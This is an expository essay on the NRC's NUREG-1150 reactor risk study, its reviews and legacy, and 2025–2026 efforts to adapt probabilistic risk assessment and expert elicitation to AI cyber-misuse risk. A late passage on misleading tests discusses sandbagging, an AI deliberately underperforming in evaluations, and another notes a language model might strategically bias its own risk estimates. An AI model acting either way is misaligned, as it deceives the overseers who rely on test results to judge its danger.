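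The committee had more confidence in a low estimate for large releases if it relied partly on a strong containment rather than mainly on a very low core damage frequency. A well-designed containment offers much the same protection whatever started the accident, including causes that the analysts overlooked.

### The 1990 reviews

All three groups that reviewed the second draft in 1990 recommended publication. Kouts's nine-member committee, which included Norman Rasmussen and experts from Germany, Sweden and Britain, called the study a major step forward but considered its treatment of human error and use of expert opinion the weakest parts. The expert panels had too many analysts and too few people with practical engineering experience, and some experts had to supply several thousand numbers each. The committee also thought the procedure was so expensive that nobody was likely to repeat it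 on that scale for several years.

LeSage's committee called the study a major achievement that should replace WASH-1400, but advised readers to treat expert opinion with some scepticism and pointed out that project staff, not the panels, had supplied many of the inputs. It considered the simplified source term codes, which produced about 20,000 source terms for Surry alone, perhaps the least exact part of the work.

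The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was the most critical. It wanted only people who thoroughly understood the study's limitations to use the results. It wrote of the behaviour of molten cores that "with insufficient information there can be no experts." It would have preferred the NRC to choose panel members mainly for their knowledge rather than to represent a wide range of views. The budget could pay for only about 20% of the experts, so the rest came from the NRC and organisations that worked for it. The committee was also disappointed that, after almost five years and $17 million, the staff would draw hardly any conclusions about other plants.

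The three reviews were not independent, because LeSage also sat on Kouts's committee and the advisory committee had read the other two reviews before writing its own.

### Use in regulation and a critique

In January 1991 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1991) announced that the study would be a significant source of technical information for its rules on severe accidents. Plant owners were then examining their own reactors for weak points, and the study gave them models and data to start from. In 1995 the commissioners, who had been far more cautious about PRA in 1979, adopted a policy of using it in all regulatory matters as far as the methods and data allowed. The study was still in use in March 2012, when it became an exhibit in the hearing on renewing the licences of the Indian Point reactors in New York.

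By 2000 the NRC was allowing plant owners to cut back tests and inspections of safety equipment on the basis of their own risk assessments. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety, called for a halt to this practice in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (2000). It argued that the owners' estimates were too optimistic because analysts assumed that plants met every safety requirement, although plants reported more than 1,000 violations a year. The analysts also assumed that ageing did no damage and that reactor vessels could not fail.

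The group also compared plants of the same design. By the owners' figures, some events were 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at Callaway in Missouri than at Wolf Creek in Kansas. Watts Bar in Tennessee at first appeared 13 times more likely to have an accident than Sequoyah, but a recalculation reduced the ratio to two.

NUREG-1150 partly answers this, because it found that similar plants can differ in ways that matter. Peach Bottom's diesel generators were about ten times as reliable as those at an average plant because they were well maintained. But maintenance probably doesn't explain why a ratio fell from 13 to two when it was recalculated. The group also complained that the owners had not estimated the consequences of accidents, but NUREG-1150 did estimate them. The group's points about reactor vessels and ageing do apply to NUREG-1150, and Kouts's committee had raised both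 in 1990.

### SOARCA and Fukushima

In 2007 the NRC began another study of Surry and Peach Bottom, called State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA). Its analysts simulated a few accidents in detail, including blackouts at both plants and, at Surry, accidents that bypass the containment. According to World Nuclear News, they concluded in a 2012 draft that the accidents, even if nobody stopped them, would develop much more slowly and release much less radioactive material than earlier studies had suggested. The accidents would cause "essentially zero immediate deaths", and the risk of fatal cancer was thousands of times below the safety goal. Because the analysts studied only selected accidents, their results concern the harm those accidents would do and cannot confirm a plant's total core damage frequency.

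In March 2011, when that work was nearly finished, a tsunami flooded the emergency power equipment at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. NUREG-1150 had already identified this type of accident, a blackout, as the leading internal cause of core damage at Peach Bottom, whose reactors are similar to those at Fukushima.

NUREG-1150 did not give floods the same attention. It excluded external flooding at Surry from the detailed analysis as too rare. It also relied on equipment shared between neighbouring reactors, such as the connections that cut Surry's estimate to a third. At Peach Bottom it assumed that any one of four shared generators could power both reactors. A flood across the whole site can disable shared equipment when the reactors need it.

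Fukushima also allows a rough check on the frequencies. By March 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,000 reactor-years, with major core melts at three sites: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Surry's mean frequency for accidents starting inside the plant was 40 per million reactor-years. If major core melts happened independently at that rate, the chance of three or more by March 2011 would have been about 2%. Adding fires and EPRI's earthquake estimate raises the rate to 76 and the chance to 9%. Using Livermore's earthquake estimate instead raises them to 171 and 43%. This suggests that a frequency without external hazards is a poor guide to how often cores melt, though the world's reactors vary too much in design and operation for this check to show that Surry's estimate was wrong.

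Nobody died of acute radiation sickness at Fukushima, which fits SOARCA's conclusion about immediate deaths. But the authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people, many of them for years, and the American safety goals cover deaths but not the loss of homes and land. Kouts's committee had pointed out in 1990 that many European countries aimed to prevent releases that would make large areas unusable for a long time, and that the NRC had summarized its results in a way that made them hard to compare with such goals.

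### Current guidance on expert judgment

The NRC's 2024 guidance, by Xing and Morrow, sets a different aim for expert panels, which is to represent "the center, body, and range of the technical community's views". Under that standard, a 20% weight for one seismologist's model would be justified only if the weight reflected the model's standing among informed specialists generally. Xing and Morrow also recommend workshops in which experts challenge and defend their judgments, whereas the NUREG-1150 panels did not discuss their probabilities. They leave further guidance on how to weight the experts to future work.

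The NRC has used expert elicitation in a new PRA that extends to harm outside the plant. The PRA also covers human error and accidents at low power or during shutdown, which reviewers in 1990 had identified as gaps in NUREG-1150.

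## Applying the method to catastrophic AI risk, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 several research groups proposed estimating the risks of AI systems roughly as engineers estimate the risks of reactors. They draw mainly on general nuclear practice, so their link to NUREG-1150 is mostly indirect. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power with aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five fields combine probabilistic estimates with fixed requirements that rule out certain unacceptable events, and the paper argues that AI regulation should do the same. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites a 2016 report by Xing and Morrow as evidence that the NRC uses expert elicitation successfully. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues,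 2026) names the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as its inspiration.

The method is hard to transfer to AI. Reactor analysts can count failed pumps and valves, but *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that a modern AI system cannot easily be divided into parts with known failure rates. Developers train such a system on data instead of writing its decision rules, and it may fail in ways they did not foresee.

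### Wide bands for unprecedented hazards

Wisakanto's group, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, designed a procedure that assessors carry out in a workbook. The assessors search for hazards using a checklist of the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They then trace how each hazard could lead to harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm, much as analysts do with event trees and fault trees. For each path, they estimate likelihood and severity and record their evidence and assumptions. A report card combines the results.

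When a hazard has no track record, the assessors choose a broad band, such as an order of magnitude, instead of a single probability. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, summarise the likelihood calculation as

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

Suppose an assessor puts the probability of the capability between 0.1 and 1, of misuse between 0.01 and 0.1, and of harm between 0.001 and 0.01. The product then lies between one in a million and one in 1,000. If the limit on acceptable risk were one in 100,000, the assessor could not say whether the system met it.

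Assessors also cannot choose a band for a hazard nobody has thought of. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving an ample margin for such cases, but someone still has to judge how large it should be.

### From benchmark scores to annual losses

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI aim for a more precise result, such as a probability distribution for the annual damage from one kind of cyberattack. Their method has six steps.

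The analysts first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. Their example has 560 combinations. They keep a few that are plausible, mostly resemble past attacks, and in which AI might make a difference.

Next they break each scenario into four factors:

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

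They break the probability of success down further, because an attacker has to complete several steps, such as getting into a network and then encrypting its files. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds 60% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 8% of the time. Raising each step's success rate to 70% more than doubles the overall rate, to 17%.

The third step is to estimate every factor for a world without AI, using crime statistics, incident reports and case studies. A specialist then reviews the figures. To test this review, the team secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to one specialist, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one person.

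In the fourth step, the analysts pick a measurable indicator of AI ability for each factor. They use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and rank the tasks by difficulty.

In the fifth step, expert elicitation, the analysts ask experts to imagine that a given task is the hardest one an AI system can solve, and to estimate each factor if attackers had full access to that system. The uplift is the increase in each estimate over the world without AI. The analysts repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, so that they can later use a new system's benchmark score to look up its risk.

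Finally, they fit distributions to the answers and run the calculation many times with random draws, much as the NUREG-1150 analysts did.

In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The annual damage is $20 million. If AI raises the number of groups by 20%, the attempts per group by 25%, the damage per success by 10%, and the success rate from 5% to 8%, the annual damage rises to $53 million, about 2.6 times as much, even though no single factor doubles.

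### Nine models of AI-aided cyberattack

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They considered more than 20 benchmarks and chose Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

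The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They gave estimates for only one scenario, in which criminals hold a small company's data to ransom. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons, in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering as five invented experts. One human specialist reviewed its answers for implausible values.

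The AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs. A hypothetical system able to solve every task in both benchmarks raised the risk significantly further. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

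The estimated damage fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransom attacks on large companies. The reason given in the language model's output was that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The fall is probably also an artefact of the language model's ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline. Suppose that without AI, 95% of attacks cost $1 million and 5% cost $100 million, for a mean of about $6 million. An estimate of "$1 million to $3 million" leaves out the rare, expensive attacks and so lowers the mean to about $2 million.

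The ranges were wide, and generally widened as assumed AI ability increased. In the scenario the experts estimated, a few very high values pulled the mean above at least three quarters of the simulated results. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. As a result, the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language model's. The other eight scenarios have no human estimates to compare with, so their results may also be too low. Murray and colleagues call all the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

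### Two ways of questioning experts

The team's elicitation protocol is called IDEA, for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. It resembles the NUREG-1150 procedure in some ways and differs in others.

| | NUREG-1150 | Cyberattack models |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Seven panels of three to ten people | One group of nine |
| Questions | 28 issues | Ten factors, each at five levels of AI ability |
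| How they answered | In interviews, nearly always alone | Alone, in two rounds |
| What they discussed | Evidence and methods, but not their probabilities | Each other's estimates and reasons |
| Weights | Equal | Equal |

With IDEA, experts see one another's numbers, then revise their own in private. This can expose misunderstandings, but it does not fully remove the pressure to conform that the 1990 analysts wanted to avoid.

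The two methods also combine experts' answers differently. The NUREG-1150 analysts averaged each panel's distributions issue by issue. Murray and colleagues pick one expert at random for each run and use that person's answers throughout. Suppose a risk is the product of three factors, and one expert puts each factor at 1 while another puts each at 10. Using one expert for all three factors gives a risk of 1 or 1,000 with equal probability, and a mean of about 500. Picking an expert separately for each factor gives 1,000 only one time in eight, and a mean of about 166. The newer method therefore preserves the disagreement between consistently optimistic and consistently pessimistic experts.

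### Estimating parts or totals

A simpler method would be to describe an AI system to the experts and ask how much damage it would do each year. Their estimates could allow for effects that the detailed models leave out. For example, more criminals may try an attack if AI makes it more profitable, and companies may spend more on defence if losses mount. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, and that a very detailed model can miss routes that an expert would have considered implicitly. Jackson and colleagues report that participants in a workshop of 22 experts worried that more detail could give a false sense of accuracy.

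Narrow questions, however, are easier to answer. When two experts are asked only for a total and give different numbers, they may have pictured different attacks, so the analyst cannot tell whether they disagree about the facts. A detailed model also shows which steps attackers fail at most often, which helps defenders decide where to spend money.

Dividing the problem into parts helps less for AI risk than for reactors, where many of the parts have failure records. In the cyberattack models, experts have to judge AI's effect on each part, so the division helps organise their opinions but does not supply the missing data. Asking some experts to estimate the total risk directly as well would be a useful check.

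### Scarce experts and simulated ones

Few people know both AI and the hazard in question well. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants thought meaningful estimates require both kinds of knowledge. The participants suggested that people with a strong record in general forecasting might partly make up for this shortage, but doubted whether that skill would extend to highly technical questions. The shortage may ease as more specialists use AI in their own work.

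Language models are cheap and available in any number, but they have weaknesses as substitutes for human experts. The five simulated experts varied less than the humans, perhaps because the same language model played all of them. They sometimes estimated less uplift from a more capable AI system than from a less capable one, although a system that can do everything a weaker one can should provide at least as much uplift. Asking a language model how dangerous language models are is also circular, since it may share their blind spots or, if capable enough, bias its answers strategically.

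Murray and colleagues reply that language models need only match human forecasters to be useful, because they would make far more estimates feasible. But models and human experts could agree and both be wrong. The human answers also had problems. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Malcolm Murray and Anna Katariina Wisakanto helped write the workshop report, so it partly assesses their own methods, although it describes the weaknesses openly.

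### Probability and ignorance

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology questions whether probability is the right way to express what people know about AI catastrophes. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) uses the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those three sides, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But you know only that at least one of the six sides has a star and that up to four could. Lohn calls 1/6 the Belief and 4/6 the Plausibility, and the gap between them measures your ignorance.

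A single probability doesn't show how much an expert knows. In Lohn's scheme, probability is the evidence for an event divided by the total evidence for and against it. One expert might assign 0.25 to evidence for a catastrophe and 0.75 to evidence against. Another might assign 0.001 and 0.003, and the remaining 0.996 to ignorance. Both would report a probability of 25%.

The split panel on Peach Bottom's containment shows what the scheme could add. Suppose one expert is certain the wall will melt through and another is certain it will not. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.5. A rule that treats conflict as ignorance gives a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 1, showing that the experts have not settled the question, but the NRC could not have used that answer to decide whether the plant met a safety goal. A rule that discards the conflict gives no answer, because it would require dividing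 by zero. Lohn acknowledges that different rules can produce different and sometimes strange results, and that experts may be no better at estimating Belief than probability.

NUREG-1150's distributions give more information than a single number can, and its records of the experts' reasoning show where they disagreed. Lohn also accepts that cyber intrusions are common enough for statistics. The objection is most serious for risks such as humans losing control of an AI system, because there are no past cases to count and no baseline without AI. Murray and colleagues hope to extend their method to such risks.

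### Adversaries and misleading tests

An attacker, unlike a failing valve, looks for whatever the operators have left undefended. NUREG-1150 avoided this problem by leaving out sabotage. The cyberattack models include attackers but hold defences fixed as AI improves, because Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI sooner than defenders. Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers can get around any safeguards in the AI system. Both assumptions tend to make the estimates too high.

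Other simplifications make the estimates too low. The models omit entirely new kinds of attack and may miss rare but enormous losses. Workshop participants thought that many current methods produce only a lower bound on risk because they cover so few scenarios. Such an estimate can help compare protective measures but cannot show that a system is safe. Because the errors run in both directions, the estimates may not even be lower bounds.

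Analysts could add the defenders' reactions, but each new factor may depend on all the others. Jackson and colleagues note that five factors form ten pairs and ten factors form 45. Analysts could instead keep the models simple and revise them often. Cyberattacks, at least, happen often enough to show when a prediction is wrong. One of the SaferAI models predicts that once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out substantially more attacks in which it steals and encrypts the victim's data. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security firms to notice, although proving that AI caused it would be hard.

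A system that performs worse in tests than in use is a harder problem. It might do so because the testers failed to bring out its full ability, or because it deliberately held back, which researchers call sandbagging. Since every risk model relies on test scores, this would make them all too low at once, like a common cause failure in a reactor. If there is a 5% chance that the tests are misleading, and the true risk would then be 100 times the estimate, the expected risk is

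0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95 times the estimate.

The 5% chance accounts for most of the total. Murray and colleagues assume in their current models that the test results are accurate, but they expect uncertainty about that accuracy to outweigh every other factor once analysts include it.

### The problem of speed

NUREG-1150 was published in December 1990 but described its plants as they were in about March 1988, 33 months earlier. Reactors usually change slowly, although Zion's owner made important changes during that time. AI systems change much faster. METR, which tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that their time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon is the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled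 person. METR's tasks mostly involve software.

At that rate, the length of tasks AI systems can do would double about nine times in 33 months, growing nearly 600-fold. If a system could do one-hour tasks when the analysts froze their description of it, then by the time they published, its successor could do tasks of about 14 working weeks.

The mapping from benchmark scores to risk is meant to reduce this delay by letting an analyst look up the estimate for a new system without questioning the experts again. But it works only until AI systems can solve the hardest task, after which every better system gets the same estimate. The best Cybench score that Murray and colleagues report rose from 12.5% in May 2024 to about 55% by October 2025. The experts' answers also depend on how criminals and defenders behave, which can change even if the score doesn't.

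Workshop participants generally wanted analysts to update a risk model whenever something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, and not only on fixed dates. They doubted that the field had the resources to keep up. Murray and colleagues estimate that experts need up to a month of part-time work to complete one risk model. The same small group could take nine months to work through all nine cyberattack scenarios in turn, long enough for two and a half doublings at METR's rate.
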